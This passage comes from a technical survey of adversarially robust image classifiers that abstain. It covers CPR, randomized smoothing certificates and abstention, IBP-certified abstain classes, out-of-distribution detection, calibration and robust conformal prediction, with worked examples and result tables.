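| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.507 | 0.457 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.800 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the confidence threshold reduced the loss by 1.3 points, while CPR reduced it by 8.4 points. No other confidence-based method in the comparison had a loss below 0.500 at 8/255 or 0.849 at 16/255. The results come from a single training run and 1,000 test images, so each loss near 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.6 points. CPR's advantage over the threshold is larger than that in every row where rejections carry no penalty, and is close to it only on MNIST at 0.3.

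The MNIST results show the drawback of a large rejection radius. At a budget of 0.3, CPR did much worse under the linear ramp than a network that never rejects. An adversary using the full budget could make CPR fail on at least 99.6% of the digits, nearly always by forcing a rejection. Theorem 1's geometry explains this. The base network failed on every digit at 0.4, so every digit was within 0.4 of a wrong label, and a perturbation of 0.3 could bring almost any of them within 0.1, the rejection radius, of that label.

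On CIFAR-10 the smaller radius did much less harm. Even if every forced rejection counted as an error, CPR's accuracy with the TRADES network was 45.9% under the strongest single attack of that kind, compared with 48.7% for the same network without rejection.

### Why 43% of the images still fail

About half of CPR's failures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 happen without an attack. With the TRADES network, it rejected 9.6% of clean images and misclassified another 12.4%, so it failed on 22% of them. An adversary could make it accept and misclassify roughly another 21%.

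Theorem 1 suggests why CPR can't do much about these. With a radius of 1.4 steps, an exact version of the rule is only guaranteed to do as well at 8/255 as the base classifier does at 6.6/255. It doesn't protect an image that the base classifier misclassifies after a change of 4 steps, if the adversary can get far enough past the boundary. With a larger radius, the rule would protect more images but also reject more clean ones.

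A better base classifier would probably help more. The leading model on RobustBench fails on only about 26% of CIFAR-10 images at this budget without rejecting anything. Chen and colleagues used a small ResNet-20, and their experiments don't show how much CPR would add to a much stronger network.

CPR also makes every prediction slower. It needs m forward and m backward passes through the network, plus two forward passes to get the two labels. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one, the ten-step version needs about 32 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, whereas a confidence threshold adds almost none.

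### Is a PGD search a sound check?

If the search finds a different label within the radius, the input is that close to the boundary, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a different label nearby. As Laidlaw and Feizi note, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. Every input CPR rejects therefore meets its rule for rejection, but some inputs it accepts may meet that rule too, and an adversary can look for wrong answers at points where the search fails. Chen and colleagues found that more search steps improved CPR's robust accuracy with rejection, as expected if short searches miss nearby boundaries.

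Their MNIST results also violate a bound on exact rules. With a budget of 0.4 and a radius of 0.1, an exact rule's robust error with rejection can't exceed the base classifier's robust error at 0.3. (This part of the proof holds for any number of classes.) But the TRADES network had a measured error of 10.7% at 0.3, while CPR built on it had 13.3% at 0.4. So for at least 26 of the 1,000 digits, either CPR's search missed a nearby label or the attack on the base network missed an adversarial example.

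The attacks on CPR may be unreliable too. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a two-part test for attacks on detectors. The tester first modifies the defense so that adversarial examples certainly exist and checks that the attack finds one that avoids rejection. An attack could pass this part while ignoring the detector, so the tester also checks that the attack can find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An adequate attack must pass both parts, but passing them doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough.

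### A stronger attack and a successor

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, wrote a different attack for this kind of defense. Several of them had also worked on CPR. Their attack maximizes

cross-entropy(x, y) + λ · ‖x − p(x)‖

where p(x) is the point within the rejection radius at which the two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. If the boundary lies outside the radius, the closest approach to it should be at the edge, so a large distance between x and p(x) suggests that the system will accept x. The attack drops the second term while the label is still correct, because that term would discourage x from crossing the boundary. Like Chen and colleagues, they avoided differentiating through the inner search. They treated p(x) as fixed, and found that a more exact gradient was very expensive and gave no better results.

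They tested the attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a PGD check at a radius of 2/255, a system very similar to CPR. Its robust accuracy with rejection was 59.2% under AutoAttack but only 45.8% under the new attack. Their adversarially trained network without rejection scored 44.8% under AutoAttack, so the check would add only about one point. An exact check with this radius would guarantee at least the base network's accuracy at 6/255, which is normally several points higher than its accuracy at 8/255. If 45.8% is right, the PGD search probably missed many nearby inputs with different labels.

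However, another table in the same paper gives 63.4% for adversarial training with rejection, apparently against the same attack. Palumbo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. With that figure, the check would add almost 19 points. The experiment is a good reason to run the new attack on CPR's own networks, but it doesn't establish how robust CPR is.

Their own defense, TLDR, waits for a batch of test inputs and retrains the classifier on them, without labels, before applying the PGD check. The attacker has to perturb the batch before this training and can only practice on copies of the defense. TLDR had a robust accuracy with rejection of 73.9% on CIFAR-10. A version that didn't train on the test inputs still scored 72.5% under the same kind of attack, so nearly all of the result comes from the PGD check and the attacker's lack of access to the final network. TLDR also needs a full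 training run before it can classify each batch, which rules out applications that need quick answers.

A sound check would need a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary instead of an upper bound. One way to get it is to limit how fast the network's scores can change with the input, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that compute such a bound along with their prediction and abstain unless the bound proves that the label is stable. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach, a network with a known Lipschitz constant can provide the bound in a single forward pass. A loose bound makes the system reject more inputs than necessary, but the system never accepts an input that is too close to the boundary.

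## What abstention means in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary for any network architecture. The system adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy with a network called the base classifier f, and returns the most common label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f would assign most often across all possible noisy copies. The system draws the noise for each color value separately from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, called the noise level.

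A smoothed classifier can also abstain but, unlike a network with a trained abstain class, it usually does so because it has drawn too few noisy copies of the input to determine which label is predicted most often for them. Abstaining for this reason does not mean that the label is likely to be wrong.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for this method. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 distance below

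R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula also holds with a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B. For example, if p_A is at least 0.99, then p_B is at most 0.01. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst case, which is the base classifier that would lose the most votes when an adversary moves the input. That classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the near side of the boundary, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from the input, which is 1.16 when σ = 0.5. Moving the input a distance d toward it reduces the label's share of the votes to Φ((1.16 − d)/0.5), which reaches one half at d = 1.16. Any other base classifier with the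 same vote loses its lead at that distance or later. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about the base classifier, because with a flat boundary the label changes just beyond 1.16.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, or 24 times the radius in the example. Ordinary networks classify such images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

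### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples. They wrote two procedures, each with an error allowance α, usually 0.001. PREDICT returns a label:

1. Classify n noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes.
3. Calculate how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the two classes were equally common.
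4. If the answer is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY returns a label and a radius:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Classify many new copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

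PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α, and CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α. Both guarantees hold whether or not g(x) is the true label.

Large radii require many samples. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 for σ = 0.5. Raising the bound to 0.99 takes at least 688 unanimous votes. With 100,000 votes, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, while PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

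### Close votes and wrong labels

Suppose 100 noisy copies split 60 to 40 between two labels. If the labels were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5.7% of the time. This exceeds the 0.1% allowance, so PREDICT abstains. It would need at least 67 votes for one label to return an answer. If 1,000 copies split 600 to 400, that probability is less than one in a billion, and PREDICT returns the leading label. The vote share is still 60%, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence of which label is more common.

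CERTIFY can also abstain no matter how many samples it draws. If the leading class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, the formula gives a radius of 0.18 for σ = 0.5, and PREDICT returns the leading class once it has enough copies. CERTIFY still abstains, because its bound treats all the other votes as going to a single class. Cohen and colleagues chose this simple bound because they found that most of those votes usually do go to one class.

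They also measured how often PREDICT abstains and how often it is wrong. The table shows their results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column is the error rate among the answers that PREDICT returned.

| Noisy copies | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 30% |

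With 10,000 copies, PREDICT almost never abstains but gets 30% of the images wrong. In nearly all of these errors, PREDICT returns the same label g would, so they don't violate the guarantee.

Selective risk rises with the number of samples. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples reduces abstentions by 11 percentage points, and about 4 of those points become right answers while 7 become wrong ones. A close vote therefore signals a likely mistake, and PREDICT with few samples accidentally works as a weak confidence threshold. An operator who draws more samples loses this benefit. To reject doubtful inputs on purpose, the operator has to set a threshold on the vote share or another confidence score.

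### The effect of the noise level

More noise allows larger certified radii, but it can also make the smoothed classifier wrong by a wide margin. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) describe a class that fills a ball of radius 1, surrounded by another class. In two dimensions, with the input at the center and σ = 0.5, about 86% of the noisy copies stay inside the ball, so g returns the right label with a radius of 0.55. With σ = 2, about 88% land outside, and g returns the wrong label with a radius of 2.4. This certificate is valid, but it covers the whole ball, so g returns the wrong label everywhere inside it.

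The table shows how the noise level affected Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that CERTIFY labels correctly with at least the stated radius.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% |

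The zeros follow from the sampling limit of 3.8σ. Some classes also lose more clean accuracy than others. Súkeník and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy across the CIFAR-10 classes rose from 7.6 points at a noise level of 0.12 to 12.2 points at 0.50.

Abstentions become more common too. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) smoothed a two-class model that flags high-risk patients in health insurance records, with α = 0.01. The column of wrong answers below is based on the assumption that their accuracy figures count abstentions as failures, which would explain why accuracy rises with the number of copies.

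| Noise level | Noisy copies | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 99.84% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 99.86% | 0.03% | 0.11% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 81.95% | 8.12% | 9.93% |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 84.21% | 3.63% | 12.16% |

At the higher noise level, using five times as many noisy copies reduced the abstention rate by 4.5 percentage points. About half of those abstentions became correct predictions and half became incorrect ones, as expected from near-ties between two classes.

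Súkeník and colleagues proved that the noise level can hardly vary between inputs in high dimensions, which severely limits the obvious improvement of using less noise for inputs near the boundary and more for the others. If a CIFAR-10 image has p_A = 0.999, its certificate cannot cover any neighbor whose noise level is less than 95.3% of the image's. They also showed that several earlier methods that chose the noise separately for each image gave invalid certificates.

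### Forcing an abstention inside the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified radius. Inside the radius, the original label is sure to remain the most common, but its lead may be tiny. For the earlier example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99, radius 1.16), the table gives approximate abstention rates at α = 0.001 with a flat decision boundary, the worst case in the proof.

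| Size of perturbation | Votes for the original label | Abstains with 100 copies | With 1,000 copies | With 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80% | under 1% | almost never | almost never |
| 1.00 | 63% | 78% | almost never | almost never |
| 1.10 | 55% | 99% | 56% | almost never |
| 1.15 | 51% | over 99% | over 99% | nearly 90% |

Anywhere inside the certified radius, PREDICT still returns a label other than the certified one with probability at most α. If the certified label is correct, an adversary can force a rejection but almost never an accepted error. The certificate therefore limits robust error with rejection, apart from the error allowance, but not standard robust error, which counts these rejections as errors. Certified accuracy describes g, which nobody can compute exactly, and PREDICT may abstain on the same images under attack.

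The allowance applies to each call separately because PREDICT draws new noise every time. When two labels are nearly tied, PREDICT answers at most about once in 1,000 calls, and about half of those answers are wrong. An adversary who submits the same image 2,000 times could therefore get about one wrong label on average.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the label keeps a clear lead. With 100 copies, a label that keeps at least 80% of the votes will get the necessary 67 more than 99% of the time. In the example, this holds up to a distance of

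σ · (Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.80)) = 0.74

With 10,000 copies, a share of 54% is enough, and the distance is 1.11. So an operator can prevent most forced abstentions by using more copies, but 10,000 took about 15 seconds per ImageNet image.

### Counting every vote

If there are few possible altered copies, the system can classify all of them and has no sampling error. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for adversarial patches. The base classifier sees one narrow band of columns at a time, with the rest of the image blanked out. On CIFAR-10, a band four pixels wide has 32 possible positions, which gives 32 votes. A 5 × 5 patch overlaps eight of these bands. Changing eight votes can reduce the winner's lead by at most 16, so a lead of 17 is certain to survive. Because the system counts every possible vote, it never has to abstain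 because the vote is close.

The base classifier can still abstain from an individual vote when no class has a high enough score. Suppose that 18 bands vote for the right label, one votes for a wrong label and 13 abstain. The right label leads by 17, which is enough for a certificate. If the 13 had to vote, they could all vote for that wrong label, which would cut the lead to four.

The score threshold lets a band abstain or vote for several classes. On MNIST, where many bands are completely black, it raised certified accuracy from 22% to 53%, with each version using its best band width. On CIFAR-10 it raised certified accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.1%. Almost every band of a natural photograph contains some information, so there is less reason to abstain.

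### Certified bounds on the confidence score

Standard smoothing counts a vote the same whether the base classifier's confidence in the label was 51% or 99%. A label can therefore have a large certified radius even if the base classifier had low confidence on nearly every noisy copy. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, found almost no correlation between certified radius and softmax confidence in Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models with σ = 0.25.

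They average the softmax scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes, and return the class with the highest average. If a class has an average score of s on the clean input, a perturbation of size d can only move it to a value between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + d/σ)

An operator can use these bounds to guarantee accept-or-reject decisions made with a confidence threshold. The table shows three inputs with σ = 0.25, perturbations of up to 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, ignoring sampling error.

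| Clean score, true class | Clean score, strongest wrong class | Lowest score, true class | Highest score, wrong class | Guaranteed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.26 | Right answer |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.56 | Right answer or rejection |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.68 | None |

The lower bound rules out forced rejections, and the upper bound rules out accepted errors.

Kumar and colleagues also derived tighter bounds that use the whole distribution of scores. They estimate the share of noisy copies above each of several score levels, calculate how much the perturbation could reduce each share, and add up the results. Suppose 90% of 100,000 copies give a class a score of 0.95 and the rest give it 0.7, for an average of 0.925. With the same noise and perturbation as above, the bound based on the average alone guarantees a score of about 0.65, while the tighter one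 guarantees about 0.80. In their experiments, the tighter bound certified considerably more images.

In theory, smoothing supports a guaranteed threshold rule. However, the experiments used only the lower bound, so they don't show how often the upper bound would rule out an accepted error on real images. A working system also has to estimate the average scores from samples, so it needs a safety margin around the threshold. The guarantee only makes the decision stable, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure that the confidence score reflects the chance of being right.

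The vote share can also serve as the confidence score, since each vote is a score of 0 or 1. Accepting only inputs with a certified radius of at least ρ means requiring a vote share of at least Φ(ρ/σ). This is a sound version of rejecting inputs near the decision boundary, with the same tradeoff. If a correctly labeled input has a radius of 1.16 and ρ = 0.5, a perturbation must be at least 1.66 to cause an accepted error, but 0.66 may be enough to force a rejection.

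### When to count abstentions

Jin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an experiment determines whether the system should be allowed to abstain. They use smoothing to protect privacy, because if many similar inputs get the same label, someone who sees only the label learns less about the input. When they report certified radii, they count abstentions, because an input without a certificate has no radius and leaving it out would overstate the protection.

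When they test attacks, they make the system return the majority label every time. One attack uses changes in the label between similar images to try to reconstruct the face of a person the network recognizes. A system that abstained often could defeat this attack by not answering, so the experiment would show little about smoothing. With forced answers, 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.05, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21%, and the classifier's accuracy was 98.4%.

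This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of smoothing, but it tests a different system from PREDICT. PREDICT's limit on wrong labels depends on abstaining when the vote is close. When two labels are nearly tied, a system that always answers will return the second most common one almost half the time.

Visible abstentions can also weaken the privacy guarantee. Jin and colleagues proved that someone who sees the output can barely distinguish an input from a neighbor inside its certified radius. Their proof assumes the output is g's label, which is the same for both, but PREDICT may return a label for one and abstain on the other. In the worst case above, with 100 copies, it would nearly always return a label for the original input and abstain 99% of the time on a neighbor at distance 1.10, so an observer could almost always tell them apart.

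## Certificates that a perturbed input is rejected or classified correctly

A smoothing certificate proves that an adversary cannot change an input's most common label. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained networks for which a program can prove the weaker guarantee that every perturbed version of an input is either rejected or classified correctly.

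Like CARL, these networks have an extra abstain class. Let z_y, z_a and z_k be the logits of the true class, the abstain class and a wrong class k. The certificate proves that

max(z_y, z_a) ≥ z_k for every wrong class k and every perturbation within the budget

An ordinary certificate has to prove that the true class scores at least as high as every other class (z_y ≥ z_k) under all allowed perturbations. This certificate lets the true class score highest under some perturbations and the abstain class under others. Ties aside, it rules out accepted errors but not forced rejections, because the abstain class may score highest after even a tiny change to the input.

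### Interval bound propagation

Exact methods of checking this condition are too slow for large networks. Interval bound propagation (IBP), from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), instead calculates a range for every unit, one layer at a time. If a layer has weights W and constants b, and its input ranges have midpoints m and half-widths r, then its output ranges have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Most layers then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so IBP applies it to both ends of each range.

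Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, and the adversary can change each by up to 1.

| Unit | Formula | Clean value | IBP range | Value at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| h₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2 | 0 to 4 | 2 |
| True class | h₁ | 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| Wrong class | 4 + h₂/4 | 4.5 | 4 to 5 | 4.5 |
| Abstain class | 11 − h₁ | 5 | 3 to 7 | 7 |

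The network classifies the clean input correctly. Without the abstain class, an adversary could get the wrong label by moving the inputs to 3 and 1, but with it the network rejects that point. IBP can prove that no other perturbation within the budget causes an accepted error. Neither the true class nor the abstain class always has a higher logit than the wrong class, but the average of their two logits is always 5.5 and the wrong class's logit never exceeds 5, so at least one of them is always higher. In larger networks, the program searches for a weighted average of the two logits that stays above the wrong class's logit for every perturbation within the budget.

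IBP's ranges contain every possible value, but they can be too wide. In the example, the true class's score falls at most 0.5 below the wrong class's score, but IBP allows a gap of 1 because it combines h₁ = 4 with h₂ = 4, although h₂ is 2 whenever h₁ is 4. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so IBP works best on shallow networks and on networks trained to keep its ranges narrow.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues therefore used the bounds in training. Their loss has three parts:

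total loss = robust loss + λ₁ · (robust loss with abstention) + λ₂ · (clean loss)

The robust loss is the same as in adversarial training, and the clean loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The robust loss with abstention is the smaller of the cross-entropies for the true class and the abstain class, also under the worst perturbation. CARL estimates its worst-case loss with an attack, which may miss the worst perturbation, whereas this method minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed with IBP.

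### Several abstain classes

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, argue that a single abstain class may not cover all the adversarial images. In their example, clean inputs lie around 0 on a line, adversarial inputs around −10 and 10, and two-thirds of all inputs are adversarial. A linear network with one abstain class has a single cut-off, so it can't reject both adversarial groups and still accept the clean inputs. With a cut-off of 5, it is wrong about 34% of the time, which is no better than rejecting everything. With two abstain classes, it can have cut-offs at −5 and 5, and its error falls below 1%.

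A deeper network could do the same with one abstain class by adding a layer that takes the highest of several abstain scores. But the extra layer makes the IBP ranges wider. In a demonstration with 400 points, IBP failed to verify 13 for a network with two abstain classes and 21 for a deeper network with one.

Several abstain classes can also collapse into one. In the example on the line, training can get stuck with both cut-offs near 5, because no small change to either reduces the error. Baharlouei and colleagues saw a similar collapse on CIFAR-10, where a shallow network did best with four abstain classes and did worse with ten than with one. To counter this, they add a penalty to the loss if the weight that the certificate gives to an abstain class, averaged over a training batch, falls below a minimum. With this penalty, performance was nearly the same for 4 to 20 abstain classes.

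The table shows their results for deeper networks on CIFAR-10, in percent. Certified error is the share of images without a certificate.

| Network | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified error, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Certified error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain class | 49.5 | 68.4 | 31.0 | 78.1 |
| One abstain class | 44.4 | 63.6 | 33.6 | 67.9 |
| Several abstain classes | 43.3 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 64.6 |
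| Several, checked with β-CROWN | 43.3 | 57.6 | 33.8 | 62.8 |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, adding one abstain class lowered both clean accuracy and certified error by about five percentage points. At 16/255, it raised clean accuracy and lowered certified error. The results with one abstain class are close to those of the certified detector that roughly matched a certified classifier at half the perturbation budget in Tramèr's comparison.

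β-CROWN is a more precise checker that considers separately the cases where a ReLU unit is on or off. The number of cases can double with every such unit, so it is too slow for training. It would probably lower the certified error of the other networks too, so the fair comparison between one and several abstain classes is 63.6% against 61.5%. The 57.6% is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. PGD succeeded on 60.3% of images at 8/255 against a network with almost the same clean accuracy, and no attack can succeed more often than a valid certified error allows. Perhaps the two networks differ, or the PGD figure counts rejected clean images as successes.

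Certified error does not count those rejections. At 16/255, IBP certified 35.4% of the images for the network with several abstain classes, but that network classified only 33.8% of clean images correctly, so it must reject some of the certified images even without an attack. Robust error with rejection counts them as errors and is at least 66.2% for this network.

### Confidence on inputs from unknown classes

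Out-of-distribution inputs belong to none of the classes, so any accepted answer to them is wrong. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used IBP to limit how confident a network can become near such inputs. For every pair of classes k and l, IBP gives a number u_kl that the difference z_k − z_l cannot exceed within the budget. Then

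confidence in class k ≤ 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl), with u_kk = 0

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%.

During training, the method lowers a version of this bound on images from a collection of 50 million varied photographs. Some of these show CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence on all of them would make the network unsure about ordinary images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case bound only to the images where it was already lowest, and trained the network to give low confidence on the others without considering perturbations. One of their CIFAR-10 networks provably gave a photograph of a chimpanzee less than 22.7% confidence under any perturbation of ℓ∞ size up to 0.01, or about 2.6 color steps.

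With a threshold above 22.7%, the system is guaranteed to reject every such version of the chimpanzee. The certificate thus limits accepted errors on out-of-distribution inputs, but it limits neither accepted errors on perturbed images of the known classes nor forced rejections. Ordinary certified training reduces accuracy, but Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss. This is probably because their network only has to give low confidence near out-of-distribution inputs, not tell classes apart there. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports a similarly small loss with a method that also ensures that confidence decreases far from the training data.

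### Calibration under attack

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) bound the average quality of the confidence scores. They use smoothing certificates for each input's label and confidence to calculate the worst possible Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 (for a right answer) or 0 (for a wrong one).

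In the worst case, every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has its highest. ACE is designed to produce this same outcome. For example, if two right answers can fall to 0.6 confidence and one wrong answer can rise to 0.7, the worst Brier score is (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.7²)/3, or 0.27.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because a small change in confidence can move an answer into a different bin. Emde and colleagues search for the worst arrangement with a numerical solver, which may miss it, so the result is an estimate and not a proof. On CIFAR-10, the estimated worst-case error of their baseline models was 10.9% for an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 and 56.4% for a radius of 1. Training on calibration attacks reduced the estimate for a radius of 1 to 47.1%.

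Neither measure directly limits accepted errors or forced rejections. The Brier score limits accepted errors indirectly, since each one adds at least τ² to the sum when the threshold is τ. With τ = 0.9, the baseline's worst-case score of 0.087 at a radius of 0.05 limits accepted errors to 10.7% of the inputs the calculation covers. At a radius of 1, the score is 0.36 and the limit is 45%. A right answer just below the threshold adds only 0.01, so the score puts almost no limit on forced rejections. The calculation leaves out every input whose label the adversary might be able to change.

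### Prediction sets as abstentions

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The operator gives each label a score, such as its softmax probability, and finds the cut-off q that the true label reaches on 90% of a held-out calibration set. For a new input, the system returns every label that scores at least q. The guarantee holds on average over inputs from the same source as the calibration set, however inaccurate the classifier is. A system that answers only when the set has exactly one label is a selective classifier. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to guarantee error rates for such classifiers when there is no adversary.

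Small perturbations break the ordinary guarantee. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that imperceptible changes can drastically reduce how often the set contains the true label. A robust prediction set includes every label whose score might have reached q on the clean input:

1. Calculate an upper bound on each label's score over all inputs within the budget of the one received.
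2. Return every label whose upper bound is at least q.

The inputs considered include the clean one, so if the true label's clean score was at least q, its upper bound is also at least q. The 90% guarantee therefore still holds.

The sets can become much larger. Suppose q = 0.2 and the bounds come from smoothing with σ = 0.25 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. A label needs a score of only 0.033 to enter the set. For scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the ordinary method returns one label and the robust method returns all three. With the robust method, a system that answers only when the set contains one label would therefore reject the input.

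The robust guarantee limits accepted errors to 10% of all inputs on average. Selective risk can be higher. If only 20% of the sets have a single label, and the 10% that miss the true label are all among them, half of the accepted answers are wrong. The guarantee does not limit forced rejections, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that an attack can greatly enlarge the sets while they still contain the true label.

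Much recent work aims to make the prediction sets smaller or faster to compute. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds the scores using networks with a known Lipschitz constant. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input, but the noise must be random, because an adversary can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed.

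### Agreement among classifiers

Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, certifies that every classifier consistent with some labeled examples would give an input the same label. The method works on the features of a fixed network and considers only classifiers whose margins change at a rate of at most L. A class's margin is its logit minus the highest other logit. If a labeled image of a cat has a margin of at least m for "cat", then every other class has a margin of at most −m + Ld at distance d from that image. When this bound is negative, no consistent classifier can choose another class. The system answers if only one class remains and abstains otherwise.

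With m = 2 and L = 1, a single labeled cat forces all consistent classifiers to assign the label "cat" to everything within a distance of 2. If the network places a photograph of a dog at a distance of 1.5 from that cat, they all label the dog "cat", and the certificate for that wrong answer is valid. Khosravani states that the guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. Rejectron also abstains where consistent classifiers disagree, but its proof assumes that one of them is always right.

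The certificate takes an image's features as given, but an adversary who changes the pixels may change those features greatly. The certificate therefore does not limit how often an attack makes the classifier accept and misclassify an image, or reject it.

### The cost of certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used smoothing to certify 70.1% of predictions on ImageNet for an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, with 2,000 passes through the network per image. Predictions were both certified and correct for 56.1% of all images.

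One proposed substitute for the certificate needs less computation. The operator runs the certificate on a few hundred unlabeled images, then sets a confidence threshold that the uncertified ones rarely pass. Each new image then takes 51 passes, one on a noisy copy for the threshold check and 50 on other noisy copies to predict the label. With this method, 56.1% of predictions were approved, and 48.5% of images were both approved and correct.

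The substitute's guarantee holds only on average. At most 5% of inputs may be approved after an adversary has changed their label, but any particular approval could be one of these. To stay within 5% under perturbations, the threshold must meet a stricter limit on clean calibration images. With σ = 0.5, that limit is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% for a radius of 0.5. At the larger radius, the method approves only 29% of predictions. If the system runs the full certificate whenever the quick check fails, it approves 72.4% at the smaller radius but needs an average of 829 passes.

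*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which certify each input in one pass, to between one and two billion parameters. Zargarbashi and colleagues list the larger version's certified accuracy on ImageNet as 41.2%, well below the 56.1% from smoothing at the same radius.

### Is a certified answer safe to accept?

The ImageNet results of Zargarbashi and colleagues for ordinary smoothing show how often a system that accepts only certified answers is wrong on clean images.

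| Required ℓ2 radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 24% |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |

A larger required radius lowers the selective risk, but even at 0.75 one certified answer in ten is wrong. The certificate only ensures that an adversary within the budget can't make the classifier accept a label that differs from its prediction on the clean image. The adversary can still push a misclassified image further into the wrong class until it is certified, or push a correctly classified one toward the decision boundary until it is no longer certified.

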